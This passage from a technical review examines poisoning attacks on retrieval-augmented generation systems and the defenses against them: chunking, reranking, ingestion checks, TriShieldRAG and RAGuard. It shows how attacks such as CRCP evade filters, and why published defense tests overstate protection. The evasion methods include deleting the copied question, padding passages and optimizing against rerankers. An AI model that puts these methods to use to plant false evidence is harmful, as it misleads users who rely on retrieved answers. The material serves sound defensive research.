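The loss on clean searches in the last row seems substantial, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the loss as small. Across four retrievers on this dataset, RAGPart lowered clean retrieval by 18 to 37 points and RAGMask by 9 to 20. A relevant document may rank highly because of one name or technical term, and RAGMask deletes such words. A more lenient setting avoids the loss but loses much of the protection. On the financial dataset FiQA, AdvRAGgen succeeded 95% of the time without a defense. RAGMask cut this to 7% at a setting that lowered clean retrieval from 74% to 66%, but only to 49% at a setting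 that left clean retrieval intact.

The attackers tuned their documents to the retriever and did not optimize against either defense. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that adapting to RAGPart would be difficult, because a poisoned fragment would need an unusually large embedding to dominate the average. An attacker has an easier option. When the retriever compares embeddings by their dot product, the similarity of an average is the average of the similarities:

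$$q \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i\Big) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q \cdot f_i$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question and $f_i$ is the embedding of a fragment. No fragment has to dominate if all are moderately relevant. The paper's analysis assumes that a combination is compromised once it contains two poisoned fragments. Under this assumption, an attacker who controls two of the five fragments compromises three of the ten combinations, and one who controls three compromises seven. One static attack scattered its added tokens through the document and still failed, but its designers had optimized those tokens for the embedding of the whole document, not for the fragments.

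ProGRank, like GMTP, probes the retriever's gradients instead of hiding words to see how the rank changes. All of these methods work only if the attacker has artificially raised the document's rank. Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that their method may fail when a false document can be retrieved without such manipulation, such as one that places Mount Everest in Spain. The retriever treats that document as relevant to a question about where Everest is. PoisonedRAG's false texts for HotpotQA could also be retrieved without manipulation.

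## Ingestion checks, rerankers and stacked defenses

Every filter described so far lets some poisoned passages through, so an operator might combine several, hoping each catches what the others miss. Most RAG systems already split documents into chunks before indexing them, and many rerank the retrieved chunks before the model reads them. Developers added both steps to improve answers, but they can also disrupt an attack.

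### Chunking and reranking

Chunking can separate the part of a poisoned document that gets it retrieved from the part that contains the false claim. Reranking adds a second test of relevance, usually with a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. This is slower than comparing embeddings, so the system reranks only the retriever's best candidates and keeps the top few.

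In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three older attacks and their own, CRCP, with and without these steps. Joint-GCG, one of the older attacks, optimizes a passage against the retriever and the answering model together. The table gives the range of attack success rates across six answering models and the three usual benchmarks.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
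|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| PARADOX | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

To explain the drop, Nie and colleagues measured how much of a document's similarity to the question survives in its best chunk:

$$\text{SRR} = \frac{\max_{c \,\in\, \phi(D)} s_r(q, c)}{s_r(q, D)}$$

Here $\phi(D)$ is the set of chunks cut from document $D$, and $s_r$ is the retriever's similarity score. Rerankers reliably promoted chunks with a ratio of at least 0.70. With 128-character chunks, the median ratio was 0.81 for CRCP and 0.30 to 0.34 for the older attacks. None of the older attacks' documents reached 0.70.

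Chunking probably does not explain all of the drop. A standard PoisonedRAG passage fits in a single chunk of 512 characters, which would give a ratio of 1. The older attacks' medians at that size were only about 0.7, so the documents in this test were presumably longer. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compared 432 configurations of a RAG system under an attack that plants single paragraphs. Chunk size was not among the five factors that most affected whether the retriever returned the poison or how high it ranked. But the study tested only chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, both large enough to hold a paragraph.

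Other experiments also found a smaller effect from reranking. In the CamoDocs tests, PoisonedRAG succeeded on more than 60% of the HotpotQA targets despite reranking. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that reranking lowered its attack's success rate by 10.7 percentage points. The share of questions with a poisoned passage in the top ten fell from 84.6% to 73.2% with a small reranker and to about 68% with two larger ones. When the system also combined embedding search with another retrieval method, the attack still succeeded 41.5% of the time.

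A reranker ranks passages higher when they answer the question directly. A well-written poisoned passage does that, so a reranker can't be relied on to reject a passage for being false. It can still remove passages whose wording suits only the retriever, which makes it useful against attacks that don't account for it.

### Attacks that survive both steps

CRCP includes chunking and reranking in the attack's objective. A language model first writes a passage that makes sense on its own and states the attacker's answer. The attacker then replaces words to maximize

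$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rr}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{boundary}}$$

The first term is similarity to the question, averaged over several ways of splitting the document into chunks. The second is the reranker's score, and the third measures how closely the words in each chunk relate to the question. The last term penalizes passages whose similarity changes when the chunk boundaries move. The attacker does not know the target's chunk size and optimizes against an openly available reranker with a similar architecture.

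With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 92% of the time using the full objective. Success fell to 14% with only the retrieval term, about the same as PoisonedRAG, and to 56% when only the reranker term was left out. The importance of the third term is unclear because the paper's table shows a drop to 43% without it, but the text describes a loss of only 19 points.

Small chunks weakened CRCP but didn't stop it. With 128-character chunks, it succeeded about 80% to 85% of the time when the system embedded each chunk separately, and less often, but still above 70%, when the system embedded the whole document before dividing it. Adding a defense also had a limited effect. CRCP succeeded 68% to 79% of the time against TrustRAG and 70% to 78% against AstuteRAG, although its objective contains no term for either defense.

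*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, an ICML 2026 paper, reaches a similar conclusion. Reranking strongly weakens earlier attacks, but the paper introduces one that makes very small changes to a convincing false document to get it past the reranker. This attack outperformed earlier ones across several datasets, language models and rerankers, and could succeed with a single planted document.

### Checks before the question is known

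An ingestion check can protect every later question by keeping a poisoned document out of the collection. However, the defender has to assess the document without knowing which question the attacker is targeting.

The check that Pathak and Sharma attacked looks for hubs, documents that rank highly for many unrelated questions. It keeps a set of $n$ sample questions, called sentinels. For a new document $d$ with embedding $E(d)$, it calculates the share of sentinels for which $d$ would enter the top ten:

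$$h(d) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\, i : \langle E(d), q_i \rangle > \tau_i \,\}\big|$$

Here $q_i$ is the embedding of sentinel $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the similarity a document needs to enter that sentinel's top ten. The operator sets the cut-off for $h(d)$ so that the check rejects 1% of ordinary documents. A document aimed at one question can pass easily because it ranks highly for few others. For half of the 10,200 questions in the test, even a document with the same embedding as the question would have passed.

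Pathak and Sharma therefore added checks on whole batches of documents, which left the attacker with about 4.5 of the top ten places. Stricter checks did not reduce that number at any false-positive rate up to 10%. The attacker lost those places only at a setting that flagged every legitimate batch of documents on one topic.

They argue that this limit applies to every check that sees only the embeddings of the arriving documents and the sentinels. Let $\mathcal{A}_\delta$ be the distribution of attack batches when the attacker spreads the documents by an amount $\delta$, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the distribution of legitimate batches of the same size. Recall is the share of attack batches that a check flags, and FPR is the share of legitimate batches that it flags. Then every such check satisfies

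$$\text{recall} - \text{FPR} \;\le\; \text{TV}(\mathcal{A}_\delta, \mathcal{B})$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of batches. The batches that a check flags form one such set, so its detection rate and false-positive rate cannot differ by more than TV. The same limit applies to checks that make random choices. If TV is 0.05, a check with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 6% of attacks. The attacker chooses the spread that makes TV as small as possible.

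The inequality always holds, but it limits the defender only if TV is small. To test whether it is, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using all the geometric features they thought a defender could compute. It could not distinguish attacks from legitimate uploads at similar locations in embedding space (AUROC 0.46). When they set it to flag 1% of a mixed stream of legitimate uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the legitimate uploads at those locations.

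This experiment does not fully establish the limit. A better classifier might find a difference that this one missed, so its failure does not show that TV is near zero. The legitimate uploads in the hard comparison were also partly artificial, because Pathak and Sharma took batches of real documents on one topic and moved their embeddings to places where the hub check would admit them. The classifier perfectly separated attacks from real batches in their natural locations, including batches on niche topics. The limit therefore matters in practice only if genuine uploads often land where the attacker's documents do.

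The result also does not cover checks of a document's text or source. A perplexity filter is one such check, but it flagged none of the attack's fluent documents, which had a median perplexity of 33, compared with 41 for ordinary text. Checking a document's claims or supplier uses different information, so its effectiveness cannot be inferred from the inequality.

Defenses can also use the questions users ask after documents are added. Pathak and Sharma built a monitor that looks for groups of recently added documents that rank for very few different questions. A legitimate upload on a new topic usually answers many questions, while an attacker's documents are meant for one. The monitor caught all 300 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, but these attacks did not adapt to it. Pathak and Sharma note that an attacker could adapt by targeting a popular question, waiting until the documents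 are no longer recent, or submitting queries to create false demand.

### How much protection layers should add

Suppose that a poisoned passage has to pass three filters, each of which misses 20% of such passages. The share that passes all three is

$$\Pr[\text{all miss}] = \Pr[M_1] \times \Pr[M_2 \mid M_1] \times \Pr[M_3 \mid M_1, M_2]$$

where $M_i$ means that filter $i$ misses the passage. If the filters fail independently, a passage that has passed one has no better chance of passing the next, so the result is $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.8\%$. If they all miss the same passages, both conditional probabilities are 1 and the result is 20%, as if the operator had installed only one filter. If each conditional probability is 0.8, the result is 12.8%.

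Filters can fail together when they miss the same kind of passage. Suppose 80% of the poisoned passages are garbled and 20% are fluent, and all three filters catch every garbled passage but miss every fluent one. Each filter then misses 20% of the poisoned passages, and so do all three combined. An attacker who learns this will write only fluent passages, and the miss rate will rise to 100%.

Even independent filters offer less protection than 0.8% suggests if the attacker can test passages before using them. The attacker needs five attempts on average to find a passage that gets through one filter, and 125 to find one that gets through three independent filters, which is a real increase but still feasible for a program.

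False positives also accumulate. If three filters each independently remove 5% of clean passages, together they remove 14.3%. Layers that fail in different ways are better at stopping attacks, but they discard more good evidence.

### TriShieldRAG: three layers against one attacker

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a three-layer defense and then tried to evade it. The first layer scores each document separately for repetitive wording and signs of the standard attack, including an exact copy of the target question, and blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more. They designed this layer for ingestion, when an operator would not yet know the target question. The check for a copied question fits better after retrieval, where they say the layer can also run.

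The second layer gives each retrieved document a trust score,

$$\text{trust}(d) = 0.45\,\text{prov}(d) + 0.35\,c(d) + 0.20\,\text{rel}(d)$$

and drops any document below 0.35. Here $\text{prov}$ rates the document's source, $c$ measures how much of its wording also occurs in the other retrieved documents, and $\text{rel}$ is the retriever's relevance score. In the third layer, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer from the remaining documents. If no two agree, the system discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and takes a second vote.

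The test used PoisonedRAG's released passages, five per question, and the full Natural Questions collection of 2.68 million passages. The adaptive attacker removed the question from the front of each passage and gave the document an ordinary title, but left the false text unchanged.

| Attack success rate | No defense | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, static | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, adaptive | 56% | 62% |
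| HotpotQA, static | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, adaptive | 86% | 85% |

Nearly all of the protection against the static attack on Natural Questions came from one rule in the first layer, which adds 0.5 to a document's score if it contains an exact copy of the question. Every static passage scored 0.500, just enough for the layer to block it. Removing the question lowered this part of the score to 0.000. The overall score then depended on repetitive wording and ranged from 0.10 to 0.31, so all 500 adapted documents passed, as did all 500 for HotpotQA and all 500 for MS-MARCO.

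Removing the question from the front of the passages weakened the attack, which then succeeded on only 56% of the Natural Questions targets even with no defense. An attacker facing an undefended system would therefore keep the question and succeed 79% of the time, compared with 62% for the better of the two attacks against TriShieldRAG. By this comparison, the defense lowered the success rate by 17 points on Natural Questions and by four on HotpotQA. The whole reduction came from the first layer, which made the attacker give up the copied question, and the other two layers added no measurable protection.

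### Why the other layers did not help

The second layer favours documents that share wording with the rest of the retrieved set. Poisoned passages repeat the same claim, so their wording overlaps more than that of independent documents. They began to score higher for consistency than clean documents once they made up 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the layer to help as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were poisoned.

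The source rating should have offset this. In the experiment, the system labelled the planted documents as untrusted, which gave documents from unrated sources an advantage of $0.45 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.18$. But when four of the five documents were poisoned, the most trusted one was poisoned for 32% of the Natural Questions targets and 63% of the HotpotQA targets. An operator who could label poisoned documents this reliably could delete them. A real attacker's documents would probably get a better rating, and the attack would probably succeed more often.

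Mohanty and colleagues tested the second and third layers without the first by placing a fixed number of poisoned passages among five documents. Agreement is the winning answer's share of the vote, averaged over 100 questions.

| Poisoned passages among five | Attack success rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
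| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when every document was poisoned and nearly every answer was wrong. They had different training, but they read the same documents and so made the same mistake. RobustRAG avoids this by taking each vote from a different passage. Using models from several companies does not separate the votes in this way.

It is less clear why TriShieldRAG did worse than no defense on Natural Questions. Mohanty and colleagues suggest that poisoned documents had become the most trusted, so the second retrieval discarded clean ones. In their controlled test, however, this never happened when three or more of the five documents were poisoned. The choice of models is another possible reason. The undefended system used one model, while the panel included a small version of Llama. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or noticed the contradiction, but the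 two smaller models outvoted it. Even without an attack, the second retrieval wrongly discarded a clean document on 11 of 100 questions because the models had worded the same answer differently.

### When layers work together

Two layers reinforce each other when the edit that evades one makes the passage easier for the other to catch. Clustering and perplexity filters do this somewhat, because the word changes that spread CamoDocs passages apart also raised their perplexity. Chunking and reranking seem to do it very little, since CRCP passes both with short, self-contained text that answers the question. Such text also tends to be fluent. If an ordinary paragraph can pass every layer, adding another layer of the same kind will not stop it.

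Layers are more likely to fail independently if some use information the attacker did not write. An operator could record who supplied each document, or track which questions retrieve it. Mohanty and colleagues propose using source information before comparing the documents with one another, and limiting how many retrieved documents can come from one source. They have not tested either step, but each could reduce the number of poisoned passages that reach the later layers. An attacker could respond by opening several accounts or compromising a trusted one, which takes more effort than removing a question from the front of a text.

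## Why published tests overstate protection

Without its adaptive test, TriShieldRAG would have looked like a strong defense because of its rule against copies of the target question. Those copies come from the way researchers build their test poison, and an attacker can easily remove them. Kumar and Sahaym investigated how many other published results may depend on similar cues.

### Cues in the test poison

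A survey of 21 published evaluations of RAG defenses found eight that verifiably used poisoned passages containing the target question word for word. Another five used poison with a different cue, such as a fragment repeated up to ten times. In one of these five, the poisoned passages had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones always had 100, so a detector that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used other kinds of poison, and six gave too little detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-positive rate at the deployed threshold.

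The filter that lost most when the question was deleted was RAGuard, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, developed from the idea of a perplexity filter. RAGuard retrieves three times as many passages as the model needs and splits each passage $R$ into two halves. If $f$ is the average surprise per token, it computes

$$\text{PD}(R) = f(R_{\text{first}}) - f(R_{\text{second}}), \qquad \text{PM}(R) = \max\big(f(R_{\text{first}}),\, f(R_{\text{second}})\big)$$

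The defense removes a passage if the difference PD is unusually high or low, or if the maximum PM or the passage's similarity to the question is unusually high. The cut-offs for "unusual" mark the most extreme 2.5% in each direction in a sample of 1,000 passages from the collection.

Kumar and Sahaym ran this filter and others on the passages released with PoisonedRAG, then deleted the question from the front of each passage and reran the filters. The collection held about 24,000 passages from Natural Questions, and the system retrieved ten per question. For comparison, they added a detector that mainly checks whether a passage contains the question.

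| Filter | AUROC, with question | AUROC, question deleted | Miss rate, with question | Miss rate, question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 0.953 | 0.758 | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.773 | 0.729 | 100% | 100% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | – | – | 0% | 7.0% |
| RAGDefender | – | – | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| Check for the question | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0% | 88.2% |

RAGuard missed more passages once the copied question was removed, and its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%, so there was no drop in false alarms to offset the extra misses. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages. When the passages still contained the question, a simple check ranked them perfectly. A filter's near-perfect result on such passages is therefore no evidence that it can detect anything except the copied question.

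The two clustering filters lost much less because the five planted passages remain similar to each other after the deletion. CamoDocs shows that an attacker can reduce that similarity too.

A high removal rate can also hide damage to the system. Kumar and Sahaym took ten passages, five poisoned and five clean, and ran TrustRAG's released clustering code on the five that ranked highest. When the poisoned passages included the question, they filled an average of 4.8 of the top five places. TrustRAG removed 99% of them, but it left the model with no passages at all on 84 of 100 questions. Without the question, poisoned passages filled only 2.4 of the five places, and TrustRAG removed 85% of them. Deleting the question therefore makes poisoned passages less likely to be retrieved. The figure of 93% comes from a top ten in a small collection and would probably be lower in a collection of millions.

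### When the ranking survives and the decision fails

The length of the poisoned passages can distort a test in the same way. In Kumar and Sahaym's medical collection, the poisoned passages were so much shorter than the clean ones that word count alone separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers removed this cue by padding the poison to a normal length, first with sentences from clean documents and then with the words of those sentences shuffled.

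The shuffled filler is a control that gives the passage a normal length and ordinary vocabulary but adds no coherent content. If a filter fails with both kinds of filler, the fluency of the added text cannot be the reason. The table shows the miss rates. The learned filter is a small neural network that Kumar and Sahaym trained on features such as a passage's length and its overlap with the question.

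| Filter | No padding | Clean sentences | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned filter | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 51.9% | 0% |
| Perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% |

The retriever still returned 84% of the passages with clean sentences and 96% of those with shuffled words. TrustRAG probably failed because the padding made the five passages less alike. RAGuard and the perplexity filter failed only with fluent filler, which lowered the average surprise, while random words raised it. An earlier draft of the study attributed the perplexity filter's failure to length, but Kumar and Sahaym withdrew that claim after the shuffled test.

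The learned filter is the clearest example of a defense that ranks passages well but fails to catch the poisoned ones. With shuffled filler, its AUROC was still 0.953, meaning it scored a poisoned passage higher than a clean one about 95% of the time, yet it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages.

The filter estimates the probability that a passage is poisoned and removes it if the estimate reaches 0.5. It had learned to treat short passages as poisoned, so padding the poisoned passages lowered the estimates for nearly all of them to below 0.5. Most of these estimates were still higher than those for clean passages, so the order of the estimates, and therefore the AUROC, changed little.

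With the threshold lowered to allow a 5% false-positive rate, the filter would have missed 32% of the poisoned passages instead of nearly all of them. But an operator would first have to notice that the filter had stopped working, and ordinary traffic would have shown no sign of this, since the deployed threshold flagged no clean passages before or after the attack changed. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both the copied question and the length cue, the AUROC fell to 0.50, so no threshold would have helped.

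This failure is specific to one network. When the researchers retrained it without the length feature, its miss rate with shuffled filler fell to 2.6%, and a different kind of model trained on the full feature set missed nothing. Only one of the 21 evaluations reported a ranking measure, so misleading AUROCs are a much less common fault in the literature than missing false-positive rates.

### How far to trust these numbers

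Kumar and Sahaym's study is a preprint from October 2026, and each of its main results is based on 40 test questions. It uses one retriever and collections of 21,000 to 34,000 passages. They re-implemented most of the filters themselves, and on three of the four collections they generated the poisoned passages from templates. They measured whether passages passed the filters, but only one small experiment tested whether the model then gave a false answer.

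The two cues, the copied question and the length, predicted which collections would produce inflated results. They were much worse at predicting the result for a particular defense, where the predicted direction was wrong in 40 of 90 cases.

An appendix table gives RAGuard a miss rate of 16.2% on passages that supposedly lack the question, but the main result for such passages is 76.3%. The table's description is probably wrong, because the retrieval rate it lists is 99%, the same as for passages that include the question.

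The experiment with the deleted question is the most reliable evidence because it uses the original attack's passages and changes nothing else. TriShieldRAG's adaptive test gives independent support.

### Rare poison and false alarms

Even a correctly measured filter can perform very differently in use, because poison is much rarer in ordinary traffic than in a test. Let $\pi$ be the share of passages that are poisoned, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of removed passages that are actually poisoned is

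$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one passage in 1,000 is poisoned, and a filter misses 5% of poisoned passages and wrongly removes 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 passages, it removes on average 0.95 poisoned ones and 49.95 clean ones, so only about 2% of the removed passages are poisoned. In a test with five poisoned and five clean passages per question, the same filter would look excellent, because 95% of the passages it removed would be poisoned.

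The difference arises because an attack poisons the passages retrieved for only a few questions, but the filter runs on all questions. With ten retrieved passages per question, a false-positive rate of 5% removes an average of one clean passage for every two questions. The false-positive rate in the example would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the removed passages to be poisoned. Few of the published tests are large enough to measure a rate that low.

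Removing a clean passage is often harmless if other passages contain the same answer. The low share of correct alarms matters more when an operator acts on each alarm, such as by having a person review the passage or by blocking its source. Clean passages would then account for about 98% of those reviews and blocks.

### Attacks prevented and attacks introduced

The attack success rate covers the whole system, so it avoids some of these problems, but it can also mislead. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) record four answers to each question without changing the model or its settings.

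| | No defense | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | $r_{c0}$ | $r_{c1}$ |
| Poisoned passages | $r_{p0}$ | $r_{p1}$ |

Each $r$ is the share of questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Matching the answers question by question separates two effects of a defense under attack. Let $P$ be the share of questions on which it prevents the attacker's answer, and $J$ the share on which that answer appears only with the defense. The net benefit is

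$$N = P - J = r_{p0} - r_{p1}$$

A report that counts only $P$ overstates the protection. The clean row gives $H = r_{c1} - r_{c0}$, which shows whether the defense produces the same false answer when there is no attack.

Dahal and Xiong tested 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B and five retrieved passages. They adapted TrustRAG and the keyword version of RobustRAG to a common system, so the results may not exactly match those of the original implementations. On HotpotQA, with one poisoned passage per question, TrustRAG prevented the attacker's answer on 20 questions but introduced it on 20 others. The attack therefore succeeded on 60 of 100 questions both with and without the defense.

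These counts come from string matching, which treats an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. TrustRAG tends to write long answers that discuss conflicting evidence, and an answer that mentions the false claim to reject it still counts as a success for the attacker. When the researchers read all 40 changed cases, they confirmed 16 of the 20 in which TrustRAG had apparently prevented a successful attack, but only six of the 20 in which it had apparently introduced one. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

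They then had a language model judge whether each output endorsed the attacker's answer. The table gives counts out of 100 questions, with one poisoned passage planted for each.

| Defense | HotpotQA, string match | HotpotQA, endorsed | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
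| Instruction to be cautious | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

For TrustRAG on HotpotQA, the correction changed the counts from 60 and 60 to 35 and 11, which favours the defense. String matching had hidden most of TrustRAG's benefit and, on Natural Questions, had ranked TrustRAG behind RobustRAG. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made the attack more successful by both measures.

The judge gave no clear verdict on nine undefended HotpotQA answers and ten of TrustRAG's. Even if all ten of those TrustRAG answers endorsed the false claim and none of the nine undefended ones did, the undefended system would still have endorsed it more often, by 35 to 21. The judge's clear verdicts matched those of human readers in 64 of 69 cases.

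It is unclear whether TrustRAG also keeps its answers useful. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not decide whether the answer was correct in 147 cases for TrustRAG and 80 for the undefended system. A defense can reach a low attack success rate by giving vague answers, and these data don't rule out that TrustRAG does so.

A simple programming error can make a defense look stronger than it is. An early version of the test system saved only the first line of RobustRAG's final answers. On HotpotQA, the attack appeared to succeed 23 times out of 100 with one poisoned passage per question and 26 times with five. After Dahal and Xiong recovered the full answers, the counts rose to 60 and 91.

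A test can also overstate protection by using too few poisoned passages. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for an unusual gap between the retrieval scores of the passages. With one poisoned passage per question on HotpotQA, the detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks. With five, it caught none of 96, because all five retrieved passages were poisoned and none stood out.

### Adaptive tests by the designers of a defense

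Some designers do test against attackers who know the defense, but these attackers vary greatly in strength. Cheng and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on RAGuard. In the first, GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned passages, and in the second, people rewrote them by hand to resemble clean text. The table shows RAGuard's miss rates.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, static | GPT-4 paraphrase | Human rewriting |
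|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| MS-MARCO | 7.6% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| HotpotQA | 5.9% | 6.2% | 2.3% |

Cheng and colleagues interpret these results as resilience against strong adaptive attacks. But the filter caught human-rewritten passages more often than static ones on all three datasets. An attacker who knows the defense can always use the static attack, so the best adaptive attack can't be weaker than the static one. A lower miss rate for the rewritten passages therefore means the test did not find a good attack. The paper does not describe either attacker measuring RAGuard's scores or revising a passage in response.

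The proof of RAGuard's accuracy assumes that the poisoned share of the retrieved passages is, on average, no higher than the poisoned share of the whole collection. That would hold if the system retrieved passages at random, but PoisonedRAG's passages fill most of the top five results even though they make up a tiny fraction of the collection.

The adaptive tests of RAGDefender and GuardRAG mostly involved rewording finished passages or choosing among them, whereas Choudhary and colleagues used full access to the model to optimize the text itself against their Attention-Variance Filter. Results from such different tests can't be used to rank the defenses, because a designer who runs a stronger attack will make their own defense look weaker.

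Kumar and Sahaym ran their word-swapping attack, guided only by the filter's decisions, on their own learned filter. They took real passages of the usual length and changed only the target fact before starting the attack. The filter missed 97.7% of the finished passages that the retriever returned. They then tried the same passages on other filters as a transfer attack. Their re-implementation of RAGuard missed 89.7%, far above the rates in Cheng and colleagues' own adaptive tests, even though nobody had tuned the passages against it. RAGDefender missed 36.8%. TrustRAG's clustering stage missed only 6.9% but also removed 48.7% of the clean passages.

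### Thirteen attacks and seven defenses

Comparing defenses under the same conditions avoids some of the bias that arises when designers test their own. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 attacks and seven defenses. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a specific false answer, and the other six to make the system refuse to answer.

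In the benchmark, filters that detect poison had a negligible effect on most of the attacks. Changes to the prompt or the retrieval procedure helped against attacks that cause refusals but did little against those meant to produce a false answer. Combining detection with other measures worked best but stopped only some of the attacks. The attacks were not adapted to the defenses, so these results give a favourable picture of the defenses.

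The same benchmark also suggests that ordinary tests can exaggerate the danger. Zhang and colleagues built larger versions of each dataset by adding more passages with the correct answer. The table gives attack success rates on the original datasets and the medium-sized expansions.

| Attack | Natural Questions | Expanded | HotpotQA | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
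| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |

The added passages displaced many of the poisoned ones and gave the model more correct evidence to weigh against the rest. CorruptRAG, an attack that presents the correct answer as outdated, was weakened less. Operators can't always add correct passages, since they would need to know the answer in advance. But the results mean that an attack success rate depends as much on the collection as on the defense. A filter tested where correct evidence is plentiful may look strong even if it contributes little.

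### What a credible test must report

In a credible test, researchers describe the poisoned passages exactly as the attacker inserts them, including how often they contain the question and how their length compares with that of clean passages. They also repeat the measurement with each cue removed separately. In Kumar and Sahaym's financial collection, deleting the question raised their learned filter's miss rate by 42 percentage points, and matching the length of clean passages raised it by one. In the medical collection, deleting the question raised the miss rate by one point, and matching the length raised it by 98. Either control alone would have led to opposite conclusions about the filter in the two collections.

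Operators have to set a filter's threshold before they see the attack, so testers should do the same and report the false-positive and false-negative rates at that threshold. AUROC is a useful addition because it shows whether a different threshold could make a failed filter work. Testers should compare filters at the same false-positive rate and estimate how many alarms would be false at a realistic rate of poisoning.

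A report on the whole system should include all four of Dahal and Xiong's conditions. It should separate answers that endorse the false claim from those that only mention it, and count correct answers, refusals and uncertain judgments separately. The tests should vary both the number of poisoned passages and the number of correct passages available for each question.

As in tests of image classifiers, a test report should state the adaptive attacker's knowledge and budget. It should also state whether the attacker's objective includes the defense's own score. The edited passages must still be retrievable and make the false claim. If the adaptive attack does worse than the static one, the researchers should keep improving it before reporting a result.

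Finally, a test with few questions can't rule out an attack that occasionally succeeds. If an attack fails on all 40 questions in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level. This 7% limit applies only to the attack tested, and a better attack could succeed more often.

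## What grounding can guarantee when sources are open to attack

Even a filter that passed all these tests would show only that a passage doesn't look planted. Users want to know whether the answer is right, which also depends on where the passage came from and whether its claims are true.

### Faithful, authentic and true

A grounded answer is faithful if it follows from the passage it cites. The passage is authentic if it comes unaltered from the source it names. The answer is true if it matches the facts. Any one of these properties can hold without the others.

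Suppose a factory technician asks an internal assistant how often to replace a pump's filter. The manufacturer's manual gives an interval of six months. An attacker has added a forged service bulletin to the assistant's document collection that extends the interval to 24 months and cites a review of field data. The assistant answers "every 24 months" and cites the bulletin. A citation checker finds the bulletin in the collection, along with the sentence that supports the answer, and approves the answer.

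| Cited passage | Answer | Faithful | Authentic | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged bulletin | 24 months | Yes | No | No |
| Genuine bulletin with a misprint | 24 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Genuine manual, misread by the model | 24 months | No | Yes | No |
| Forged bulletin that repeats the correct interval | 6 months | Yes | No | Yes |

The citation checker would catch only the third case. That is useful because models do misread documents and invent facts, but it gives no protection when the document is false.

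Studies of poisoning usually count how often the system gives the attacker's answer but don't run a citation checker on it, so there is little direct evidence of how often a checker would approve. The test by Pathak and Sharma comes close to providing such evidence. In that test, a model repeated a planted claim, a meaningless code that it never produced without the planted documents. All ten retrieved passages contained the code, so answers that repeated it were faithful to the retrieved text. FaithfulRAG also failed to stop the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried, which is consistent with this result.

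If a passage $p$ implies an answer $y$, then

$$\Pr[y \text{ is true}] \ge \Pr[p \text{ is true}]$$

A faithful answer is therefore only as reliable as the passage it is based on. The passages retrieved for a question can be far less reliable than the collection on average. In Pathak and Sharma's test, the planted documents filled the top ten although they made up only 0.01% of the collection. Adding unrelated documents to the collection would not help, because an attacker only has to outrank the passages close to the question.

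Some claims have no agreed fact to check against. Xu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a system to present a product as worth buying, whatever the exact question. They found no benchmark that covers such attacks and almost no defenses against them.

### What a test of the text can decide

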